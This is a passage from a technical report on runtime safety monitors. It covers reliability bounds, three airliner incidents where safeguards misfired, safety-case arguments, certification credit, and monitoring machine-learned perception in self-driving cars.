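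10⁻⁸ + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵ missed hazards per hour

The monitor still removes 99.9% of the dangerous failures, but the remaining failure rate is 500 times higher than in the first example, and no better than the first system's would have been without a monitor. The monitor is now the main safeguard, and the safety case has to treat it as one. Getting back to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour would require a monitor whose probability of imperfection is 10⁻⁶, but Littlewood and Rushby regard values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible.

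The average also combines two very different possibilities. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year would meet the hazardous condition about 3,000 times a year. The bound gives an average of three missed hazards a year. There is a 99.9% chance that the monitor is perfect and misses none, and a 0.1% chance that it is imperfect and, in the worst case, misses all 3,000.

The same arithmetic helps compare a monitor with a repair. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a repair removes the flaw, and if they are wrong, the flaw remains unchanged.

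| Response | Dangerous failures per hour from the known flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻² |
| Repair only | 10⁻⁴ |
| Monitor only | 10⁻⁵ |
| Repair and monitor | About 10⁻⁷ |

Repairing the flaw and adding a monitor lowers the risk far more than doing either alone, provided that the repair and the monitor do not rest on the same misunderstanding of the flaw. If they do, the last row understates the risk. The monitor looks better than the repair only because of the values chosen. A repair that engineers could be 99.99% sure of would bring the risk to 10⁻⁶ without adding any false interventions.

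Two further assumptions matter more for a known flaw than for an unknown one. The first is that the flaw does not corrupt the information the monitor uses. If it does, as when the train's monitor gets the train's speed from the faulty controller, *M1* is as high as the hazard rate and the monitor does not lower the risk.

The other assumption is that the monitored property matches the hazard. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a property is only a model of events in the world and may work better in some cases than in others, so engineers have to measure how reliably it recognises the hazard. If the property covers only 99% of the times the flaw causes danger, even a perfect monitor would miss one in 100. In the worked example, these misses would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the figure for faults in the monitor.

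### Learning from the monitor's record

When a hazardous condition arises every 100 hours, engineers soon have evidence of how well the monitor works, but the bound *pA* × *pB* does not handle that evidence well. *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) examines what happens when assessors take the bound's assumptions literally and update their beliefs as results come in.

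The bound assumes that an imperfect channel B fails every time A fails. Under that assumption, if A fails once and B catches the failure, B must be perfect. A single success would therefore prove that the whole system will never fail, which Popov calls clearly implausible. A real monitor can catch the usual form of a hazard and miss a rare one. If B ever fails, its probability of perfection drops to zero, and the calculation shows no benefit over A alone.

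Popov found that the assumptions remain conservative as long as neither channel has failed. Engineers can therefore use the bound for an estimate before the system enters service, but they should not use it to interpret the monitor's successes afterwards.

For a known flaw, engineers can estimate the probability that the monitor misses the condition more directly, by reproducing the condition many times and counting the misses. Multiplying that probability by the rate at which the condition arises gives the rate of missed hazards. This method doesn't assume independence, because every test takes place in the condition that matters. If the monitor catches the condition 3,000 times without a miss, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. For the flaw in the example, that would again give at most 10⁻⁵ missed hazards per hour.

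Bloomfield and Rushby say that any statistical test of this kind needs a random selection of cases in the proportions that occur in real operation, an accurate reproduction of the environment, and a correct judgement of whether each case was a success. Proving that a monitor is ten times better takes ten times as many tests. Testers cannot use this method for an unknown fault, because nobody knows which condition to reproduce.

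How often the condition arises also affects which standard reliability formulas engineers can use. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) studied a two-channel system in which demands were neither rare nor frequent. Formulas meant for rare demands were usable but became extremely pessimistic, while formulas meant for frequent demands could underestimate the danger. A condition that arises every 100 hours may well fall into this middle range, depending on how often engineers inspect and repair the equipment.

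### Where a probability of imperfection comes from

Littlewood and Rushby mention three kinds of evidence for a claim that a monitor has only a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect: a precise specification that assessors trust to capture the critical properties, a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and tests that reveal no failures. If a test reveals a failure during the final assessment, the claim no longer holds and developers have to replace the monitor.

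None of this evidence produces a number by itself, so assessors have to judge how likely mistakes are. A proof can be flawless while the specification is wrong, and the tool that checked the proof may contain errors. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience making these judgements. They take some encouragement from aviation, where software developed to the highest standards has achieved very low failure rates.

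Testing provides limited evidence that a program is perfect, because a program that fails extremely rarely can also run for a long time without failing. Zhao and colleagues report that when assessors begin with only limited beliefs about the program, in the worst case even infinitely many successful tests do not increase their confidence in perfection.

They therefore propose the idea of a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may contain faults but fails with a probability of no more than some tiny value ε. For the reactor with 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 10⁻⁴ would give a 99% chance of no failure at all. In practice, such a channel is almost as good as a perfect one. If *pB* now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

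P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − *pB*) + *pA* × *pB*

The first term covers a quasi-perfect B, which fails with probability at most ε. The second term covers a worse B and is unchanged. Setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches with illustrative figures. The assessor starts 95% confident that a program developed in this way has at least a 90% chance of being perfect. Channel A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, and ε is 10⁻⁶. The table shows upper limits after different numbers of failure-free tests.

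| Tests without a failure | Probability that B is not perfect | Probability that B is not quasi-perfect | System failure, using perfection | System failure, using quasi-perfection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 0.028 | 0.0000013 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The probability that B is not perfect stops falling at 0.028, because no number of tests can rule out a fault that almost never causes a failure. Quasi-perfection avoids this problem, but in the example it gives a better result only after millions of tests. Assessors can calculate both bounds and use the lower one, since both are conservative.

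Bloomfield and Rushby describe a related way of combining analysis with testing in the 2025 revision of their report. If assessors are 95% confident from the design and analysis that a system has no faults, and it then runs for some number of hours without failing, they can expect it to run without failing for about ten times as long again. Testing alone gives only even odds of doubling the time.

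Developers can use this to put a system into service in stages. If the first year requires confidence in 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. A successful first year then supports more hours of operation in the second. The first users bear a higher risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable if it is tolerable from the start. The argument requires future conditions to resemble past ones, so a software update or a new environment can undermine it.

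### Combining doubts about both channels

Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to deal with linked beliefs without setting aside a probability *C*. Assessors state only how confident they are in each figure separately, then "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *pA* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *pB* is below 10⁻⁴, the claims multiply to 10⁻⁸ and the doubts of 5% and 10% add to 15%. The assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, however the two beliefs are related.

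The average failure probability could still be far above 10⁻⁸, because the remaining 15% could conceal something much worse. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 95% confident that *pA* is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that *pB* is below 10⁻². If nothing limits the remaining doubt, then in the worst case there is a 5% chance that both channels are certain to fail together. The bound on the average is then about 0.05, which is useless for a critical system.

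The bound improves greatly if the assessor can also rule out extreme values. If *pA* is certainly no worse than 10⁻³ and *pB* certainly no worse than 10⁻¹, the average falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Evidence that rules out a very bad monitor can therefore help more than evidence that a good monitor is slightly better.

A reviewer of that paper doubted that assessors, who might face legal consequences for a mistake, would be more willing to state these few numbers than to describe their beliefs in full. Zhao and colleagues accept that the task is still difficult. They reply that an assessor who cannot support even these numbers cannot make a trustworthy claim about the system's reliability by this method, and that refusing is the safe and honest choice.

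## How do monitors fail, and what must the safety case then show?

A low probability of imperfection is of little use if the monitor checks the wrong property or if nothing acts on its alarm. Such mistakes contributed to three nonfatal airliner incidents between 1997 and 2005, and investigators reported on all three. None of the safeguards was the very simple, formally verified monitor that Littlewood and Rushby recommend, so the incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often it would with such a monitor.

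### American Airlines Flight 903

On May 12, 1997, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami levelled off at 16,000 feet. The crew believed the automatic throttle was holding their speed at 210 knots, but it was off. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots, stalled, rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet.

While the pilots were trying to recover, their main flight displays went blank. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the FAA, explains why. The computers that draw the displays check for unreliable data. If the roll angle, pitch angle or airspeed changes faster than a set limit, the computer resets itself and runs a self-test for several seconds. The limit for roll is 40 degrees per second, and flight recorder data confirm that the aircraft really was rolling faster than that. The captain said he lost the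 displays for two to three seconds, which left only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

Rushby describes the event as a data bus reset, but the NTSB, relying on information from Airbus, says that the display computers reset themselves. The blank screens did not cause the stall. NTSB (1997) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to use the proper recovery technique. Airbus also said that nobody had previously reported such a reset during an upset. The incident is therefore evidence that a monitor created a hazard, but not that it caused an accident.

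As Littlewood and Rushby point out, the monitor did not fail. Its designers tried to detect faulty data by looking for implausible data. A roll rate above 40 degrees per second probably does mean faulty data in normal flight, but in a stall it may be real. A formally verified program with the same specification would have blanked the screens at the same moment. The safety case must therefore support the claim that the monitored property matches the hazard in every condition the system can meet, including emergencies.

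The response also has to be safe in every state in which the monitor can trigger it, rightly or wrongly. Losing the displays for a few seconds is a nuisance in level flight, but pilots need them urgently in an upset. Because violent movement triggers the reset, false resets are most likely during an upset.

Averaging harm over all flight hours can hide this problem. Suppose a blank display does 1 unit of harm in ordinary flight and 1,000 units in an upset, and aircraft spend one hour in a million in upsets. If false resets came at random times, each would do about 1.001 units of harm on average. If they all came during upsets, each would do 1,000 units, and a safety case that multiplied the rate of false resets by their harm in ordinary flight would understate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

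The NTSB asked the FAA to require new software that would not reset during an upset, and to have airlines warn their crews in the meantime. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a much better monitor was possible with the information available. They suggest larger design changes, such as adding checksums, which are numbers calculated from a message that let the receiver detect whether it was corrupted in transit. A checksum tests for corruption directly, however violently the aircraft is moving, but it cannot detect that a sensor sent a wrong value. To catch wrong values, they suggest comparing the available sensors in a more sophisticated way.

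### Airbus A340 G-VATL

In 2005, on an A340 flying from Hong Kong towards London, the tanks feeding two engines ran dry although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had several safeguards against this, but none warned the crew in time. Barnett (2007) describes the sequence in *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL*, written for Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

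Automatic fuel transfer stopped at 19:34, almost eight hours before the first engine lost power. The fuel computer in control, known as the master, could no longer operate the pumps and valves. Its data connections to the warning computers had probably failed too, so none of its warnings reached the crew. The table shows the warnings the crew should have received as engine 1's tank emptied.

| Time (UTC) | Fuel in the tank | Missing warning |
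|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Fuel is not moving from the centre tank |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Fuel is not moving from the tail tank |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Fuel is not moving from the outer wing tanks |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Fuel is low |
| About 03:30 | None | The engine loses power |

A separate processor inside each fuel computer calculated the fuel quantity by a different method. When it found that the master had not sent a low-fuel warning, it should have cut off the master's outputs and handed control to the second computer. A programming error in the software version then in use prevented it from doing so.

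The second computer should also have taken over when the master lost its outputs. But the computer with the better health rating stays in control, and Barnett thinks earlier faults had probably left the second one with the worse rating. This part of the explanation is uncertain because both computers passed their tests after the flight.

The last safeguard was a low-fuel signal from separate equipment, which would have triggered when the tank held between 704 and 840 kilograms. At the rate the tank was emptying, that was 21 to 25 minutes before the engine stopped. The pilots could have used that time to open the cross-feed valves, as they later did to save engine 4. The warning computers ignored the signal because one fuel computer still appeared to be working.

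The crew had little reason to suspect a problem. They looked at the fuel page six times after the transfer stopped, never for much more than 12 seconds. The display normally shows a low quantity in amber, but the command to change the colour came from the master, so the figures stayed green. Fault messages from the fuel computers were so common that crews typically saw one on half of their flights. Pilots reset the computer, maintenance staff tested it again, and Airbus had told them they need not investigate further if the reset worked. On this flight the crew could not reset one of the computers after takeoff, and they continued without additional concern.

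Littlewood and Rushby suggest a plausible reason for ignoring the separate signal. The fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the fuel level more accurately, so the designers may have wanted to avoid false alarms. If so, an attempt to prevent false interventions led to a missed hazard. The routine fault messages had a similar effect on people. The formula for a monitor's risk has separate terms for missed hazards and false interventions, but in practice a high rate of false alarms can lead to more missed hazards.

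The safety case must therefore show that the monitor is independent along its whole path, from the sensor to whatever acts on the alarm. The A340's backup had its own low-level signal, but this did not help because other equipment could discard it. If the response depends on people, the case also needs evidence that they will notice the alarm and take it seriously.

Airbus later wired the low-fuel signals directly to the warning computers and changed the software so that either source could trigger the warning. The European Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive* (2006) concerns modifications to both the fuel control system and the warning computer.

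### Boeing 777 9M-MRG

On August 1, 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth, Australia, when its displays indicated that it was close to flying too fast and also close to stalling. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit has six accelerometers and is designed to exclude any that fail. Three events led to the upset:

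1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began to produce high false values. The unit excluded it, and the aircraft recorded the fault.
2. The unit restarted whenever the aircraft's power went off and on again. Its start-up software did not check the record, so it no longer recognised that accelerometer 5 was faulty.
3. On the day of the incident, accelerometer 6 failed. The unit excluded it but started using accelerometer 5 again, and sent false values to the flight controls.

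The ATSB found that the fault had been recorded and that the unit's navigation outputs stayed correct. A check that compared the sensors in use with the recorded faults could have caught the error. Rushby, however, describes the incident as a violated assumption that no monitor could have checked directly. In his account, the restart algorithm assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, and a system cannot always tell which of its sensors have failed. That is a real limit on monitoring, but this incident is a poor example of it.

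The incident instead supports the claim that a masked fault must stay masked after a restart, and that someone must repair it before another fault makes it dangerous. Operators had to replace the unit only if the crew received a status message, and then within three days. The 2001 failure produced only a maintenance message, and Boeing told the investigators that operators decided whether to act on that message "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

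A rough calculation shows why the delay matters. If each of the five remaining accelerometers fails on average once in 100,000 flying hours, and the aircraft flies 4,000 hours a year, the chance that at least one fails within three days is less than 0.2%. Over four years it is about 55%.

Johnson and Holloway argue in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that masking also left the crew less prepared. The designers expected the unit to deal with faulty data automatically, so the 777, unlike Boeing's other aircraft, had no checklist for unreliable airspeed. The pilots did not know which instruments to trust. Boeing added a checklist in December 2006.

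The manufacturers had tested every feature of the unit's navigation software but missed the error, because no test combined a failure that gave high values, a restart and a second large failure. The combination was also rare in service. The manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none had produced false outputs, because a failed accelerometer usually reads zero. Tests of a system that masks faults therefore need to cover sequences of faults and restarts as well as single faults.

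The error had been present in every version of the software, but in one early version other functions happened to suppress its effects. In 1998 the developers revised those functions to make the unit easier to repair, and exposed the error again. They had no reason to preserve the functions because nobody knew they were masking anything. After the incident the FAA ordered airlines to go back to the early version, and the manufacturer later produced a version without the error.

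One safeguard did work. The main flight computer compared the unit's values with those from a second source and limited the effect of extreme ones. Boeing had kept this safeguard even though its analysis concluded that the false outputs it guarded against could not occur. According to the ATSB, the safeguard prevented a more severe upset. This is good evidence for Littlewood and Rushby's view that a monitor is worth having even when the safety case implies it is unnecessary, because the safety case may be wrong.

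### The argument that refutes the defeater

Suppose a reviewer of the train's safety case records this defeater: "The train may take a curve too fast, because its controller underestimates the train's speed." The engineers confirm it and fit a separate radar that applies the brakes above a set speed. To refute the defeater in the revised case, they have to support eight claims.

| Claim | On the train | Main evidence |
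|---|---|---|
| The property is right | A train that stays below the set speed is safe on every curve it will meet | Hazard analysis, a survey of the route and records of past incidents |
| Detection covers the hazard | The radar detects excess speed in rain, snow and tunnels | Trials that reproduce the flaw many times in realistic conditions |
| Detection is early enough | The monitor acts far enough before the curve | A worst-case calculation, checked by measurement |
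| The response is effective | The brakes slow the train enough with a full load on wet rails | Brake tests in the worst permitted conditions |
| The monitor is independent | The controller cannot corrupt the radar's reading or cancel its command to brake | An analysis of everything the two share, including power, wiring and software |
| The implementation is correct | The monitor's program does what its specification requires | Proof, testing and review |
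| False interventions are tolerable | Unnecessary stops are rare, and safe wherever they occur | A trial in which the monitor records when it would have braked |
| The monitor adds no unacceptable hazards | Sudden braking does not throw passengers to the floor or strand the train in a burning tunnel | A new hazard analysis that includes the monitor |

As with the electric light, the argument also needs a side claim that these eight are enough. A reviewer can attach new defeaters to the side claim or to any of the eight. For example, a reviewer who knows about the 777 incident might ask whether the radar's program would still reject a faulty reading after a restart.

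The first six claims concern missed hazards, and the monitor can miss a hazard if any one of them fails. If each fails in at most one in 1,000 hazardous events, the monitor misses at most six in 1,000, whether or not the failures are independent. But if the property covers only 99% of hazardous events, that limit rises to 15 in 1,000. The property accounts for 10 of those 15, so further work on the program would make little difference.

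Proof is strongest for showing that the monitor correctly implements its specified property. To test whether the property itself is right, engineers can run the monitor on recorded data from past emergencies. Data from earlier stalls might have shown the A300's designers that a real roll could exceed their limit.

Recorded emergencies also help engineers estimate how often the monitor would intervene unnecessarily. A trial in ordinary service can measure that rate reliably for ordinary conditions, but it may include no emergencies, where an unnecessary intervention would do more harm.

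Rushby advises against diagnosing a fault more precisely than is needed to choose a response. Faultfinder, a NASA system for jet engines, had only four possible responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher. He also expects responses to work best at the level of the whole system, because a component that resets itself may have no information about the rest of the aircraft, whereas a higher-level response can use spare equipment. In the 777 incident, for instance, the autopilot could have switched to another source of data.

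The claims also affect one another. A lower speed threshold for the train would give the brakes more time but cause more unnecessary stops. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend choosing the property, the response and the required quality of the monitor together, within the safety case, where engineers can weigh the drawbacks of each choice.

If the evidence for a claim is weak, the engineers have to improve the design, restrict how the train is used or justify the residual risk. If all eight claims hold, they can mark the defeater as refuted and keep it in the case with its reasoning. Later developers will then know why the radar is there, unlike the developers who revised the 777's software in 1998, who could not know why the functions they changed were there.

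### How standards give credit for monitors

Under ARP4754, an aviation guideline that the Society of Automotive Engineers published in 1996, a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor can meet Level A. Developers assign these levels according to how much harm a function's failure could do. The rule is attractive because a small monitor is easier to develop to the highest level than a large, complicated channel.

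The Society revised the guideline as ARP4754A in December 2010. Littlewood and Rushby reported that the revisions were adding rules for calculating other acceptable combinations. Developers who want credit for a monitor therefore need to check the edition that applies to their project rather than rely on the 1996 table.

Regulators had a reason to encourage such designs. The usual limit for each catastrophic failure is one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain this limit with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems with ten possible catastrophic failures each, and each of those 100 failures occurs at the limit, the fleet can expect about one catastrophe in its lifetime. In 2006, specialists from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe expressed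 concern about relying on careful development alone to reach such a low rate in complex software. They suggested adding fault tolerance, for example through diverse or simple designs.

This credit covers only part of the argument. Rushby cites critics of DO-178B, the aviation software guideline, who say it shows that software meets its requirements but not that the system is safe. Even a Level A monitor on Flight 903 would have treated a real roll as faulty data. The credit also depends on the monitor being independent. If shared equipment can discard the monitor's alarm, as on the A340, a fault in that equipment can defeat the monitor no matter how well it was built.

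A regulator can also require a particular monitor. At the time of the A340 incident, European rules required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners. Barnett thought the omission was unjustified because the fuel systems of large aircraft are more complex and harder for pilots to check by eye. The FAA had proposed such a rule for airliners in 1987, after five recent incidents in which aircraft lost all engine power. The warning would have come with at least 30 minutes of fuel left in the tank, and no fault in the normal fuel gauges could have disabled it. The FAA withdrew the proposal in 2002 to pursue common rules with Europe. After the A340 incident, EASA agreed with the recommendation and planned to change its rules by 2009.

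### What the Copilot team did not argue

A monitor can work well for years without becoming part of a safety argument. Goodloe, Scott and Perez describe how this happened with Copilot, NASA's language for writing monitors, in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*. Work began in 2008, and the team ran Copilot much like an academic project in its early years. Interns built prototypes, and the team flew monitors on research aircraft and wrote papers. But, they write, "at no point did we argue to the flight safety folks" that the monitors were mitigating hazards found in hazard analysis.

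That statement applies only to the early years. The team later rewrote most of Copilot. Years of student work had left its code messy, and it could not handle the structures that hold most of the data in embedded systems. Flight engineers also found Copilot so clumsy that researchers were writing a lot of custom code for each monitor.

Engineers at NASA also asked whether Copilot could help protect drones from unsafe flight mode changes and from coming too close to other aircraft. A monitor that does this counts as critical flight software, so NASA's safety officials have to review and approve it. It must meet the Class C criteria in NASA's software rules, while the tool that generates it only has to meet the less demanding Class D criteria.

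For such reviews, Goodloe and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence:

- records that the team followed NASA's development process;
- a demonstration that each monitor runs in constant time and memory;
- tests of every module;
- proofs that the generated code matches the specification;
- links that let a reviewer trace each part of the code to the specification and back.

Most of this evidence supports the claim that the implementation is correct. The limits on time and memory also support the claim about timing, but only for the monitor's own calculations. Copilot helps somewhat with choosing the right property, because engineers can simulate a specification and prove facts about it before generating code. Each project has to supply its own evidence on whether the response works, whether the monitor is independent and how much harm a false alarm would do, because these depend on the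 aircraft.

Connecting the monitor to the aircraft's software can also introduce hazards. Goodloe and colleagues warn that mistakes here could cause a mission to fail. They built another tool, Ogma, to generate the connecting code automatically and reduce the chance of such mistakes.

Even good evidence has to persuade the people who approve the flight. The team was working to make its proof tool explain why a monitor is correct in a form that would convince an auditor, and reported that formal verification "requires a lot of education of the certification folks". Its experience shows that the gap between building monitors and arguing for them can persist even at an organisation with strong expertise in both formal methods and flight safety. Closing that gap took full-time staff and a controlled development process. One team's experience does not show how common the gap is.

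## Can a monitor guard a component built by machine learning?

A monitor can guard a machine-learned component well if conventional sensors and software can detect the hazard. This is much harder if detecting the hazard also requires machine learning, as when a self-driving car has to find pedestrians in a camera image.

Monitors matter more for learned components because repairs are harder. Engineers could fix the train with the wrong wheel diameter by correcting one number, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well on a set of examples. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that nothing in such a component's source code traces back to a requirement. Developers usually find a flaw by testing and then retrain the network on more examples, but they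 cannot locate the fault or prove that retraining removed it.

Retraining also undermines earlier evidence. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Any change to the code invalidates the evidence from miles already driven.

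Fixing flaws one at a time may achieve little. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which systems A and B both fail once in a million demands. A has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands, while B has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, testers will have seen nearly all of A's faults but only about 1% of B's. If they repaired every fault they had seen, B would still fail almost as often as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect general-purpose AI to resemble B.

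### Two classes of monitored system

In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby classify AI systems by what their monitors depend on. Any monitor that checks an action needs a local model, which describes the system's current surroundings, and a domain model, which describes how things in those surroundings behave. To check whether a car can safely continue, for example, a monitor needs the positions of nearby objects and the physics of braking. Engineers can usually write the domain model themselves, but the local model is more difficult.

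- **Assuredly guarded systems** have a monitor that uses no machine learning. The unmanned aircraft in its block of airspace is an example. If the monitor is simple enough to be very probably free of faults, the bound for nearly perfect monitors applies.
- **Unassuredly guarded systems** have a monitor that itself depends on machine learning, usually to perceive its surroundings. Most designs for self-driving cars belong here.

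Engineers can sometimes make an assured monitor possible by changing the concept of operation. For example, a driverless shuttle bus needs learned perception to avoid pedestrians if it shares the road, but not if it runs on an isolated track.

Cofer describes an assured monitor for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the distance to the centreline from camera images. Separate monitors estimate the same distance from GPS, acceleration measurements and conventional image processing that looks for the painted line. If the aircraft is about to stray too far, the system slows or stops it. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

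To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. But a runway is easy to monitor because its position is known and its centreline is painted on the ground. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define a monitor that is simpler to verify than the component it guards.

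### A correct check of a false picture

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can stop within 15 metres. Its monitor lets it continue if the nearest object ahead is more than 15 metres away. A pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, but the car's learned perception has missed her, so the nearest object in the local model is a truck 60 metres away. The monitor correctly calculates that 60 is more than 15 and lets the car continue. It does the same at every step until the car hits her.

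The monitor catches dangerous decisions that the car makes from an accurate picture of its surroundings, but it offers no protection when that picture is wrong. Proving the monitor's program correct would not help, as with the blanked displays on Flight 903.

The system's picture of its surroundings can also be wrong when the sensors have detected an object. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the system switched its classification of her several times between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, because of these changes, the car never predicted her path.

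One solution is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, which can use radar to detect an obstacle ahead. But this covers only some of the hazards. A US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and forward collisions account for only some of them. The American Automobile Association found that current systems had some effect against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections.

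Another solution is to use several learned perception systems with different designs and training data. This usually improves reliability, but as with Knight and Leveson's programs, engineers cannot assume that the systems will fail independently.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend combining the two in layers, as nuclear power stations do. Suppose the car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A conventional emergency monitor would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A safety system with its own learned perception could change lanes earlier as a precaution. The emergency monitor still provides the assurance, and the middle layer makes its abrupt interventions rare enough to tolerate. Layering does not help with hazards that the emergency monitor cannot detect.

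### The Certified Control argument

Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot have all three of the properties it needs:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk.
- **Sensitive:** it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

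A monitor can easily be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening. To be both, it has to distinguish real dangers from harmless objects, which takes complex perception that engineers cannot verify.

For example, a lidar measures distances by reflecting laser light off objects, but snowflakes near the car reflect it too. A simple monitor that braked only if at least 10% of the reflections came from nearby would miss a motorcycle that produced a smaller share. If engineers lowered the threshold, the car would brake for snow. Software that filters out snowflakes could solve both problems, but it would make the monitor much harder to verify.

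This argument concerns how complex perception has to be on public roads, and Jackson and colleagues do not present it as a mathematical proof. On the shuttle bus's isolated track, a simple monitor might well have all three properties.

Their solution is to make the main controller supply the evidence. For each action it proposes, the controller sends the monitor a certificate containing sensor readings it has selected to show that the action is safe. Each sensor signs its readings digitally so that the controller cannot forge them. The monitor then checks the certificate, which is much easier than finding the evidence itself.

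For a car that proposes to continue ahead, the monitor makes three checks on the lidar points in the certificate:

1. Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
2. The points extend to the edges of the lane.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

Each reflection shows that the line from the lidar to that point is clear. If the limits allow gaps of up to 20 centimetres horizontally and 30 centimetres vertically, and all three checks succeed, no obstacle both wider and taller than those gaps can be within the stopping distance.

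In snow, the controller leaves the snowflakes out of the certificate, and the remaining points are usually still dense enough. If the controller mistakenly leaves out a fallen branch, the omission creates a gap in the points and the monitor rejects the certificate. The perception error then leads to an unnecessary stop instead of a collision.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti and stopped it for the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code. The controller had 2,162, all but 98 of them from existing software libraries. The team proved by hand that the monitor's code met its specification. These tests show that the design can work, but they don't measure how often it would fail on a real road.

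The approach also has limits:

- The lidar certificate contains only the size and shape of an obstacle, so the monitor treats a paper bag like a rock. It can also miss a tall object that is narrower than the permitted gap.
- The sensors, the brakes and the low-level controls still have to work.
- A bug in the controller can produce a bad certificate when the road is clear. The car then stops for no reason, which may itself be dangerous.
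- The controller must be able to justify its actions with evidence that a simple program can check. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may be unable to do this.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Most perception systems still have conventional monitors, so engineers need to measure how much safety a monitor adds and what it costs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three quantities:

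- **Safety gain** is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety it would have with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the useful work it does without the monitor minus the work it does with it.

In the simplest version, safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are each a share of the images tested. Suppose a network misreads 200 images out of 1,000. A monitor rejects 120 of those 200, a safety gain of 0.12, and misses the other 80, a residual hazard of 0.08. It also rejects 160 of the 800 images that the network read correctly, an availability cost of 0.16. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.20, the network's error rate without the monitor.

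Guerin and colleagues found in a driving simulator that counting images can be misleading. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car had to detect him and brake. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detections changed implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations, most with faults such as smoke, glare or rain in the camera image, and evaluated the monitor in two ways.

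| What the researchers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and lost driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors in individual frames and raised false alarms in only 6.5% of frames, but it prevented only four of eight accidents and lost 80% of the driving time. Each run had 220 frames, and one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so most runs ended early. A real car could start again, so the simulation exaggerates how much driving time would be lost. The safety figures are also uncertain because they are based on only eight accidents.

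False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. Guerin and colleagues also studied a drone that looks for a safe place to make an emergency landing. If the monitor wrongly rejects the only safe place, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it is.

### Monitors for unusual inputs

Neural networks tend to make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training examples, called out-of-distribution inputs, so one common approach is to detect and reject them. But an input's being out-of-distribution is only an indirect sign of error, since a network may handle an unusual image correctly and misread an ordinary one.

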